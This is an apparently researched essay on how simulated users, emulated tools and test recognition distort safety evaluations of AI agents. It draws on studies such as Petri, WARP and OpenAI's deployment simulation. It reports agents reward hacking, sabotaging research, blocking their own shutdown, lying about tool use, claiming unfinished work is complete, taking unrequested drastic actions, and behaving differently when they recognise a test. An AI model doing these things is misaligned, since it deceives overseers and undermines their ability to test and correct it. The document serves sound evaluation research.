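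A user who never objects has the opposite effect. If an agent asks whether to go ahead with deleting `exports_old`, a person who remembers the billing program can stop it, but an overly cooperative simulator may agree. Zhou and colleagues describe an airline task in which the agent pointed out that the reservation it had found was for a different trip. GPT-4o, playing the customer, told it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The person doing the same task said no and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. This one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

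These two errors can cancel out for one version of an agent but not for another. In the following invented example, both versions search the scheduled jobs in half of their runs, and the search always leads them to keep the folder. In the other half, the old version deletes the folder without announcing it, and the new version asks first.

| | With a person | With a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
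| User mentions the billing program at the start | 20% | 60% |
| Agent doesn't search the scheduled jobs | 50% | 50% |
| User objects if the agent asks | 50% | 0% |
| Failure rate, old version | 40% | 20% |
| Failure rate, new version | 20% | 20% |

With a person, the old version fails in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of runs, and the new version, which asks first, fails in 20%. With the simulated user, both versions fail in 20% of runs. The test therefore gives the correct failure rate for the new version but shows no benefit from its training.

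The judge's rules also matter. If a judge counts any action as safe once the user has agreed to it, a simulated user that agrees to everything will lower the reported failure rate, even though the agent does the same damage.

People also give agents wrong information. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures to the customer when the customer was a person, and 40.0% when the customer was simulated. Agents also took actions the task didn't require in 7.6% to 13.3% of conversations with people, depending on the group, compared with 5.6% with the simulator. This is the closest of their figures to a safety measure, since such an action might be an unwanted return or cancellation. But some of these actions may be harmless, or the participant may have asked for them by mistake.

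A test can include such mistakes deliberately. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentGym2* that most benchmarks give agents requests that are too clean. Their 437 tasks include vague questions and questions with misremembered details, and the agents use real tools and the open internet. GPT-5 answered 46% correctly on average. The tasks measure success and have no clean versions for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much harm bad information causes. In the disk-space run, a similarly mistaken user might say that `exports_old` is left over from a migration and safe to delete. An agent that trusts this claim will destroy the billing data, and a simulated user with accurate instructions may never make that mistake.

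### Simulated users with harmful aims

One safety study supports part of this inference. In *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested agents with both well-meaning and malicious simulated users, and found that the well-meaning ones helped agents avoid risks by sharing information. If simulated users share more information than people do, agents should look safer with well-meaning simulated users than with well-meaning people. That conclusion combines evidence from two separate studies, because *HAICOSYSTEM* had no human users for comparison.

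The study has 132 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance. GPT-4o plays the user, emulates the tools and judges the result. The agent doesn't know the user's goal, and the user doesn't see the agent's tools or their output. In one scenario, smoke is coming from the kitchen of a smart home, and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire. For each scenario, the judge receives a checklist of good and bad outcomes, such as undamaged property or an unnecessary call to the fire department.

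Agents showed at least one safety risk in 62% of runs, with rates from 49% to 71% across the 12 main models. Using a single model in three roles could give those roles the same blind spots, so the researchers repeated some runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash as user and judge, and found similar overall trends. Agents facing malicious users were up to 46% more likely to behave unsafely when they had tools than when they could only talk. A harmful aim can also emerge over several messages, and such conversations revealed up to three times as many risks as a single-prompt benchmark.

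The ranking of models can depend on the user's intentions. Llama 3.1 405B was better than the 70B version at using tools and dealing with well-meaning users, but worse at dealing with malicious ones. A failure rate measured on a mixture of users therefore applies only to that mixture. If an agent fails in 80% of runs with malicious users and 40% with well-meaning ones, its failure rate is 60% in a test with equal numbers of each. If only one real user in a hundred is malicious, the rate is 40.4%.

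Reviewers found the simulated users believable in 92 of 100 sampled runs and the emulated tools free of critical errors in 94. This helps show that a failure could happen, but believable users can still be unrepresentative. A polite customer who gives every detail in the first message is believable, but a test with only such customers would be misleading.

### Tools that always succeed, and tools that fail at random

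Simulated tools can be as accommodating as simulated users. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent given a harmful task can pass it on to another agent. In the version with tools, the second agent has eight tools, four of which could help with the task. When it calls one, nothing runs, and it receives an invented reply in the correct format, as if the call had succeeded. On 49 harmful tasks, the second agent made at least one malicious tool call in 65.3% of cases when both agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, 34.7% with GPT-5 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

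Ying and colleagues argue that this design prevents real harm and isolates an agent's willingness to act from its ability to succeed. The argument is sound for an agent's first tool call, which no false success can have influenced. But the agent might not make later calls if a real mail service rejected the sender or a real firewall blocked its network scan. The results therefore support claims about what agents attempt, but they don't show how many attempts would cause harm.

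An emulator that always reports success can also hide unsafe behavior. When a real shell blocks the deletion of a protected file, one agent may stop and tell the user, while another may change the file's permissions and try again. A test in which every deletion succeeds would never reveal that the second agent bypasses safeguards. Searches create another problem, because a rule that every call succeeds doesn't specify what a search should return.

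*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) tests how tool failures affect agents. The agents fill gaps in schedules and plans, for example by choosing courses that fit a timetable and a budget. The tools look up answers in fixed files, which keeps the tests fast and repeatable. In one experiment, the researchers randomly rejected 10% or 30% of tool calls. Even at 10%, most runs of ten or more calls include at least one rejection. Performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, especially on tasks with many gaps and misleading options.

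The experiment covered one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on course scheduling, and it measured task success. In a safety test, tool failures could make an agent look safer by stopping it before it reaches the dangerous part of a task, as happened to the stalled agents in OpenAgentSafety, or less safe by leading it to try a risky workaround. Testers could check for these effects by running the same safety scenarios with and without injected failures and recording the share of runs that stall and the share that end in harm.

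Random rejection works well for comparing how agents cope with failures, because the tester controls the rate and can repeat the test exactly. However, it leaves out some of the failures that matter most for safety. For example, a payment service may time out after taking the money, and an agent that tries again pays twice. Real failures also tend to come in clusters, since a service that is down rejects every call until it recovers. An emulator or coded mock can imitate both patterns, but only if the testers think to include them.

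### Scenarios built to provoke failure

Some testers deliberately make failure more likely, for example by writing harmful tasks, putting the agent under pressure or, as in ToolEmu's adversarial mode, telling the emulator which risks to bring out. The best argument for this is that testers need fewer runs to see a failure. If an agent causes a certain kind of harm once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, they need about 10,000 runs on average to see it once. If a provoking scenario raises the rate to 20%, they need about five. They can then study how the failure happens and check whether a fix works.

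The 20% says little about how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. For that, testers also need to know how often each situation arises:

overall failure rate = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation).

If an agent fails in 40% of runs of a scenario designed to provoke failure, and one real task in 5,000 resembles that scenario, such tasks add 0.008 percentage points to the agent's overall failure rate. The one-in-5,000 figure has to come from records of actual use, because the scenarios don't show how often similar tasks occur. These records also matter for attempts to forecast rare failures from difficult prompts.

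Ying and colleagues directly measured how much provocation matters. In their main experiments, the first agent's instructions include pressure to complete the task, such as a deadline or high stakes. They removed this pressure for two models and reran the same 49 tasks, without tools. The table shows how often the second agent fully carried out the harmful task.

| Model | With pressure | Without pressure |
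|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 40.8% |

The gap between the models is 41 points with pressure and 6 points without it. Six points is three tasks out of 49, which could easily be chance, so most of the apparent difference in safety between these two models depends on how they respond to pressure. The 41-point gap is relevant if the agents will work under tight deadlines, but using it to rank the models' safety in general would be misleading. GPT-5's result changes by only two tasks, so there is no good evidence that pressure affects it.

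Provoking scenarios are more dependable for checking whether a known weakness has gone away. If an old version of an agent deletes `exports_old` under deadline pressure in 12 of 20 runs and a new version does so in none, the new version is almost certainly better in that situation. It could still fail the same way under a different kind of pressure, so testers need new scenarios as well as the old ones. The scenarios also need to be plausible. In an absurd one, an agent may behave well only because the situation looks like a test.

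## Whether the agent can tell that it is being tested

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better or worse in it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It threatens a test's validity even if every tool reply is accurate, because the agent's behavior may not show what it would do elsewhere. Emulated tools can reveal a test by sending replies that no real tool would send. Real sandboxes contain clues too, and sometimes the task alone reveals the test.

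### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

In the disk-space run, the agent might notice that the server has one user, no logs from before today and a single huge folder with a suggestive name. If asked, it could say that this looks like a test. It may still never mention the suspicion in its reasoning, and it may treat `exports_old` exactly as it would on a customer's server. Testers therefore need to measure separately whether the agent can recognise a test, whether it mentions one unprompted, and whether its behavior changes. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on awareness, and the ability to pick out a test when asked as closer to an upper bound.

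Only a change in behavior biases a failure rate. Suppose an agent fails at rate *u* when it acts as if the situation is real and at rate *v* when it acts as if it is a test. Let *q*ₜ be the share of test runs in which it acts as if it is being tested, and *q*ᵤ the same share in ordinary use. If everything else is equal, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (*q*ₜ − *q*ᵤ) × (*u* − *v*).

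With *u* at 20%, *v* at 5%, *q*ₜ at 90% and *q*ᵤ at 5%, the test shows a failure rate of 6.5% and the rate in use is about 19%. The gap disappears if the agent behaves the same either way, or if it suspects a test just as often in ordinary use. It can also be negative. An agent that takes `exports_old` for a prop might delete it more readily than it would delete a customer's folder. (An agent can also take real systems for part of an exercise, which is a danger of real sandboxes.)

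Recognition can also make a comparison between versions misleading. If training raises *q*ₜ from 30% to 90% and leaves *u* and *v* unchanged, the measured failure rate falls from 15.5% to 6.5%, even though the new version is no safer.

### How often GPT-5.2 recognised conventional tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognize an evaluation when asked and whether it mentioned being tested unprompted. They used its trajectories from ordinary ChatGPT traffic and from six groups of conventional tests. To measure recognition, they had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each trajectory and classify it as ordinary use or an evaluation. To find unprompted mentions, they had one monitoring model search the original reasoning for statements that the situation was an alignment test, which checks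 whether the model pursues the goals it should. Another searched for "metagaming", reasoning about how the work will be overseen or scored.

| Source of the trajectories | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
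| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding benchmark) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (OpenAI's private coding benchmark) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being in an alignment test far less often. Even the 26.80% rate comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests. That test, about sabotaging safety research, supplied some 6,000 of the 10,000 trajectories and had a rate of 43.68%. On eight of the other scheming tests, the monitor found no mentions, although the classifier recognised more than 99% of those trajectories as tests. A tester who relied on the model's reasoning would have concluded that these eight tests looked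 real.

The classifier's figures, by contrast, may overstate how often an agent recognizes a test. The classifier had complete trajectories and a question that mentioned the possibility of a test. An agent in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested, so a recognition rate of 100% does not mean that *q*ₜ is 100%.

SWE-Bench and MonorepoBench are the closest of these tests to a real sandbox, since the agent works on code with tools. Williams and colleagues call both "agentic" but do not specify whether real software executed the tool calls, so the two rates are not direct evidence about real execution. The classifier relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file named `solution.py`. Those features would remain if the agent's commands ran on a real machine, so real execution alone can't be expected to prevent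 recognition.

The 5.38% figure for ordinary traffic is also a poor baseline for coding agents. It covers ChatGPT conversations without attached files and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Real coding sessions might look more like tests than ChatGPT conversations do. Many of the ordinary conversations the classifier flagged came from users informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

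Tests of browser agents have similar problems. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues studied six models on four prompt-injection benchmarks (WASP, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and DoomArena), with 4,608 trajectories in total. *DoomArena* (2025) is a layer of attacks that testers can add to existing benchmarks of browser and tool-using agents. When asked about a trajectory's purpose, the models classified more than half of the trajectories as evaluations on every benchmark, even AgentDojo and WASP, which Li and colleagues rank among the more realistic benchmarks in their survey. On three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned a test without being prompted.

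### Petri, where one model writes the whole environment

Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, takes emulation further than ToolEmu did. An auditor model receives a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario and the behavior to look for. The auditor then writes the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions the agent reads first), invents the tools, plays the user and writes every tool reply. A judge model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any bias in its audits could therefore affect how safe those models appear before release.

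An environment written this way gives the agent many clues that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that without enough guidance the auditor may define suspiciously convenient tools, send obviously fake replies, or play an implausible user. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.) Contradictions between replies can therefore mislead the agent about the server and also suggest to it that the server does not exist.

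Petri also makes awareness of testing hard to count. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, and it often does so after the agent refuses or says it suspects a test. The final branch may then contain no suspicion because the auditor abandoned the branch where the agent expressed it. Souly and colleagues separately report the rate in the last branch, the rate in any branch and the average over branches.

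### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, wanted a measure that did not depend on the agent voicing its suspicions. They give a judge model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and tell it that one of them is synthetic. The judge ranks the two by realism. After pairing an audit with each of *N* real transcripts, they calculate

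realism win rate = number of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic ÷ *N*.

A rate of 50% means the judge does no better than guessing. If the judge mistakes an audit for the real transcript in 8 of 25 pairs, the audit's rate is 32%, and the judge has identified it correctly in the other 68%.

The researchers used the measure on five coding scenarios, with ten audits of each. In every scenario, the user asks the agent to fix a bug without modifying the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. Changing that test to make it pass counts as reward hacking. With ordinary Petri, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt, though the auditor still wrote the tool replies.

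Kissane and colleagues examined the judge's reasons for picking out audits from one scenario. With the library, the judge described transcripts as "too clean" much less often, and mentioned unrealistic users or artificial pressure less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of and so more chances to contradict itself.

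The increase is large, but the comparison set was small and narrow. All 25 real transcripts came from the first author's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a second set contained only 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the agent and the judge, so familiarity with its own text may have affected its rankings. The researchers partly checked this by replacing the agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 in one scenario, and this made no notable difference with either of two judges. The judges differed dramatically in how well they detected audits, so a realism win rate depends on the judge as well as the test.

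Later work suggests that stronger models are better at telling tests from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues had models compare ordinary Petri audits of themselves with real transcripts. The audits' realism win rate was 66% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku's rate is above 50%, so it tended to find the audits more realistic than real use. A tester who checks realism with a weak judge could therefore badly underestimate how often a stronger agent will notice the test.

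### When the task gives the test away

Better prompts and tools did little to make a higher-stakes scenario more realistic. Kissane and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where the agent works through coding tasks until it receives alerts that a new model will replace it, and it has the means to block its own shutdown. With the library of real material, the realism win rate was still near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The comparison set mixed coding sessions with real chats, including harmful requests, so high stakes alone should not have made the audit recognizable.

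An unusual or dangerous request can look like a test even when a real person makes it. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to rank the harmful requests as less realistic than the coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

Souly and colleagues distinguish environment-driven awareness, which comes from unrealistic users and tool replies, from task-driven awareness, which comes from what the agent has to do. To separate the two, they collected real Claude Code sessions from within AISI, summarised the tasks, and ran them again in a modified version of Petri. This version imitated Claude Code's system prompt and tools, based on the requests that Claude Code sends to its model, but another model still wrote the tool replies.

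On these ordinary tasks, the models struggled to tell emulated sessions from real ones. Most did worse than chance when they compared two transcripts, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Emulated replies therefore do not always reveal that the agent is being tested. Few other comparisons use the same tasks with both emulated and real tools, but this one measures whether models notice the difference, not whether they behave safely.

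The same setup was much less convincing when the task gave the agent a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models that made the comparison identified these sessions as tests more easily, and they often gave the sensitive, high-stakes situation as a reason, which a real sandbox would not have changed.

Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness may do little harm if the agent meets the same tasks in ordinary use. It would then suspect a test equally often in testing and in use, so *q*ₜ and *q*ᵤ would be equal. The argument is sound if the tasks occur in similar circumstances. But an agent that suspects a test whenever it sees a chance to sabotage research may lose that suspicion after months of real work at a laboratory, when sabotage could do the most harm.

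### Real agent software around emulated replies

Developers have tried to remove clues in Petri's environments that reveal a test, while still using emulation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if the action looks unrealistic. Anthropic also added more concrete background to many seed instructions, so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

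Petri 3.0 followed, with an add-on called Dish that runs the agent inside the software people actually use, such as Claude Code. Anthropic then handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the agent software starts in a container with its own system prompt and tools, but when the agent calls a tool, Dish intercepts the call and the auditor writes the result. A few planning tools run normally. If the agent in the disk-space run asks Claude Code to delete `exports_old`, the command and the tool are real, but the command never runs, so no folder is deleted.

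Dish also has to hide the container. Agent software automatically gives the model details such as the date, the operating system and the working directory. These can contradict the auditor's story, so the auditor rewrites them before the agent reads them. In a real sandbox, the details agree with each other because they describe an actual machine, but they may make it obvious that the machine is a fresh container nobody has worked on.

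Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of them rewordings of the others. The realism win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. It rose by one to two percentage points for three other models, which could be chance. Dish did not reduce how often models mentioned a test unprompted.

They also tried to improve what the auditor writes, using a method they call critique refinement. The auditor drafts its next action, and a second copy of the agent's model criticises the draft and compares the revised version with the original. In the version below, the auditor prepares four drafts, refines each one twice, and continues with the one that seems most like real use. The results cover 149 scenarios.

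| Agent | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement | Change in concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rises |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rises |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rises |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Falls |

The models still identified most audits, partly because of the scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the same task, neither Dish nor critique refinement alone brought the realism win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. AISI's earlier near-chance results may therefore not hold for newer models. But the studies also used different methods, and seeing two versions of the same task side by side may make an emulator's habits easier to spot.

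### Does recognition change what agents do?

Agents may behave the same way whether or not they recognize a test, in which case recognition would not matter. Kissane and colleagues found some evidence for this. Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly when the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. When they repeated the audits with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model known for frequent reward hacking, its rate rose slightly, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic likewise found broadly similar rates of misaligned behavior for most models after the realism changes in Petri 2.0.

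Souly and colleagues found that the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The models often carried on with the task after such a remark and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so counting every mention as a spoiled run would exaggerate the problem.

But Sonnet 4.5's unchanged behavior is weak evidence that recognition has no effect. At a realism win rate of 32.8%, the judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs, so the experiment compared very recognisable tests with fairly recognisable ones. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behavior only when it is, for example, 99% confident that it is in a test or in real use, and few of their audits can have looked real enough to rule that out.

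*WARP* has more direct evidence, because Li, Chew and colleagues changed what the agent was told and kept the benchmark the same. On DoomArena, telling the agent explicitly that it was being evaluated lowered the success rate of attacks by 10.9 percentage points. A statement of the same length that did not mention evaluation had no such effect. Attacks on the six models ordinarily succeeded 22.3% of the time on DoomArena, so if the experiment started from a similar rate, mentioning the evaluation roughly halved it.

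The bias in the original benchmark could be larger or smaller than 10.9 points. If the agents already acted as though they were being tested in half of the runs, and the statement convinced them in the other half, the difference between *u* and *v* would be about 22 points, and the attack success rate among agents that suspected nothing would be about 33%. If the agents had hardly ever acted on a suspicion beforehand, the original 22.3% would be nearly right. The statement may also have worked as a warning to look for traps, which is different from recognising a test unprompted.

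Li, Chew and colleagues also built a new benchmark of 50 tasks that lowers agents' awareness of being tested, and attacks in it succeeded 80.7% of the time. The increase may not be due to realism alone. They designed the new attacks to be challenging and adaptive, so agents might have failed more often even if they had known about the test.

The same difficulty affects the results for critique refinement. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the refined audits were less blunt, longer and more gradual, so the agents faced different situations as well as more believable ones. Ordinary audits often made a harmful aim explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The refined audits placed the harm inside routine work, and the model complied, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's worst behavior in ordinary audits was drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator. It did this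 when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to turn to. The refined audits never created that situation, and GPT-5.5's score improved.

Removing clues that a scenario is a test can also remove the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic found that several models took less unrequested initiative in the more realistic version of Petri. Manual inspection suggested that this was because the temptations appeared later and among more ordinary material, so some models never noticed them. In the disk-space run, adding hundreds of ordinary folders would make the server more believable, but the agent might then free enough space without ever opening `exports_old`, which would lower the failure rate for a reason unrelated to test awareness.

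Greater realism can lower the failure rate in other tests too. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite *Gram*, a similar auditing system for Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell close to zero when the developers made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave. They changed both at once, so the fall can't be attributed to realism alone. Still, testers should not assume that an unrealistic test always makes an agent look safer than it is.

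In OpenAI's tests, monitoring models also rated how much awareness had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average influence of metagaming was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, 50.5 in the scheming tests and 9.5 in SWE-Bench, compared with 0.08 in ordinary traffic. These scores suggest that awareness often affected the model's decisions, but they depend on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. They also don't show whether awareness led the model to behave well or to cheat, since thinking about a scoring system can lead to either.

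The models tested so far sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, and how differently depends on the model and the task. Recognition would matter most for a model that deliberately behaved well whenever it might be caught. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt sabotage only when highly confident that no one would notice. A test that the model can recognize provides little evidence against that possibility, whether the tools are emulated or real.

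None of these studies ran the same safety tasks with emulated tools and in a real sandbox while varying whether the agent believed it was being tested. Testers could do this with the disk-space task by running it in both settings, with and without telling the agent that the run is a test. If telling the agent lowers the failure rate more in the real sandbox, more agents had probably already treated the emulated version as a test. If it changes nothing in either setting, the result is harder to interpret, because the agents may be indifferent to tests or may have recognised both versions as tests from the start.

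## Emulators supplied with deployment records

Many of the clues that give a test away are details its designers had to invent, such as the user, the task and the server's history. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes these details from records of real use. It replays conversations people had with an older model and has a new, unreleased model write the next response. Williams and colleagues tried the method on chat and then on coding agents. For chat, they compared their forecasts with what the new model did after release. For agents, they gave an emulator the record of the original run. They also compared safety failures on the same tasks with emulated and real tools, which few other studies have done.

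### From recorded conversations to a forecast

The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next response in an environment that imitates the real product. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the developer's list. A grading model then labels every response for each kind on the list, and the share it flags is the forecast rate for that kind. After release, the same grading model labels real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

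The method needs no simulated user, because the messages come from real people. But those people can't react to the new response, so the method covers only one turn. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The new model also continues a conversation that the old model partly wrote. If the old model had already searched the scheduled jobs in an earlier turn of the disk-space run, the replay can't show whether the new one would have done so on its own.

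When evaluators use the same grader before and after release, an accurate forecast is evidence that the simulation matches real use, but not that the grader is accurate. Suppose a new model tells 200 lies per 100,000 responses, and the grader misses half of them both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast and the later measurement will both be 100, although the true number is 200.

The chat study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, of which 11 concern disallowed or harmful content and most of the rest are forms of deception. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, outside developers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

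### How accurate the chat forecasts were

Before a release, OpenAI usually gathers evidence with challenging prompts, a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These cover nine of the content categories. Across three releases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

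The simulation was right in five cases where the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. However, three of those five cases concern extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the forecast for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the challenging prompts got two. The researchers reconstructed the other nine after the results were known.

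The forecasts were also close to the real rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others. Any method that distinguishes the common kinds from the rare ones will score well. Recalculating from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories gives a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates.

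Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with this simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They used a scoring rule that penalizes a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed counts. The simulation did no better overall (p = 0.66). The table shows how much the individual forecasts differed, in flagged responses per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
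|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from GPT-5.2's rates. It predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, which also had the direction of change wrong.

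The overall result depends heavily on a few common behaviors. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead of the old rates, and leaving out lies about tools would put it much further behind. Separating the categories by how much they changed is more informative. The simulation was closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, because any constant bias in the simulation only adds error when the old rate is still nearly right. A developer mostly needs warning of large changes, so the method is useful despite the overall result.

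The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts were therefore blind, but some were made after the release. The March forecasts did not beat the old model's rates either. The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but by then the researchers had corrected errors they found after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat this result as confirmation.

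### Errors from the environment and errors from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Let r(X→Y) be the rate of a behavior when model X answers prompts recorded with model Y, and r(X) the rate when X is in actual use. Then

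forecast ÷ real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)].

In the first bracket, only the source of the prompts changes. In the second, the model and the source of the prompts are the same, so the difference comes from the environment or from chance. The two differences can cancel. If old prompts double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

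The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking.

This matters because a developer can repair the simulated environment before the next model exists, by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the result with the real rates. But no one can measure in advance how people will use that next model. The most recent records should help, since misbehavior rates also drift while the same model is in use.

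The finding does not measure emulated tools specifically, though, because an environment error can come from a tool that returns the wrong thing or from any other difference in how the software runs the model. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the sampling system and the one in the product, and OpenAI has since fixed this.

OpenAI later changed how it presents forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the predicted change as the ratio between the new and old models' simulated rates on the same prompts. An environment error that multiplies both rates by the same factor cancels out. This again assumes that the gap between emulated and real failure rates is the same for both models, which may not hold if, for instance, the new model relies on a tool that the old one rarely used.

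The same document gives newer figures for the environment error, from GPT-5.5 replaying its own chats. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series. This is only moderately reassuring, because an earlier version of the simulation had missed most of the calculator hacking.

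### An emulator with the original run to hand

Coding agents are much harder to replay than chats. One run can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, services and accounts, and most of that state no longer exists when the developer replays the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used an emulator. They randomly sampled about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, limited to those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original runs, GPT-5.5 was the agent in the replays, and another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the tool replies.

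An emulator normally has only a prompt and the history of the run, so any other details it produces are guesses. This emulator also had four other sources of information.

| The emulator has | What this repairs | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | A repeated call gets the recorded reply, and past outages recur | Replies to calls that the old agent never made |
| The code at that date, in a container | Local commands really run and return real output | Anything outside the code and its files |
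| Past calls and replies from other conversations | The format and usual content of a tool's replies | The facts about this particular system |
| Read-only access to network services | Facts that the service still holds | What has changed since, and the effects of the agent's own actions |

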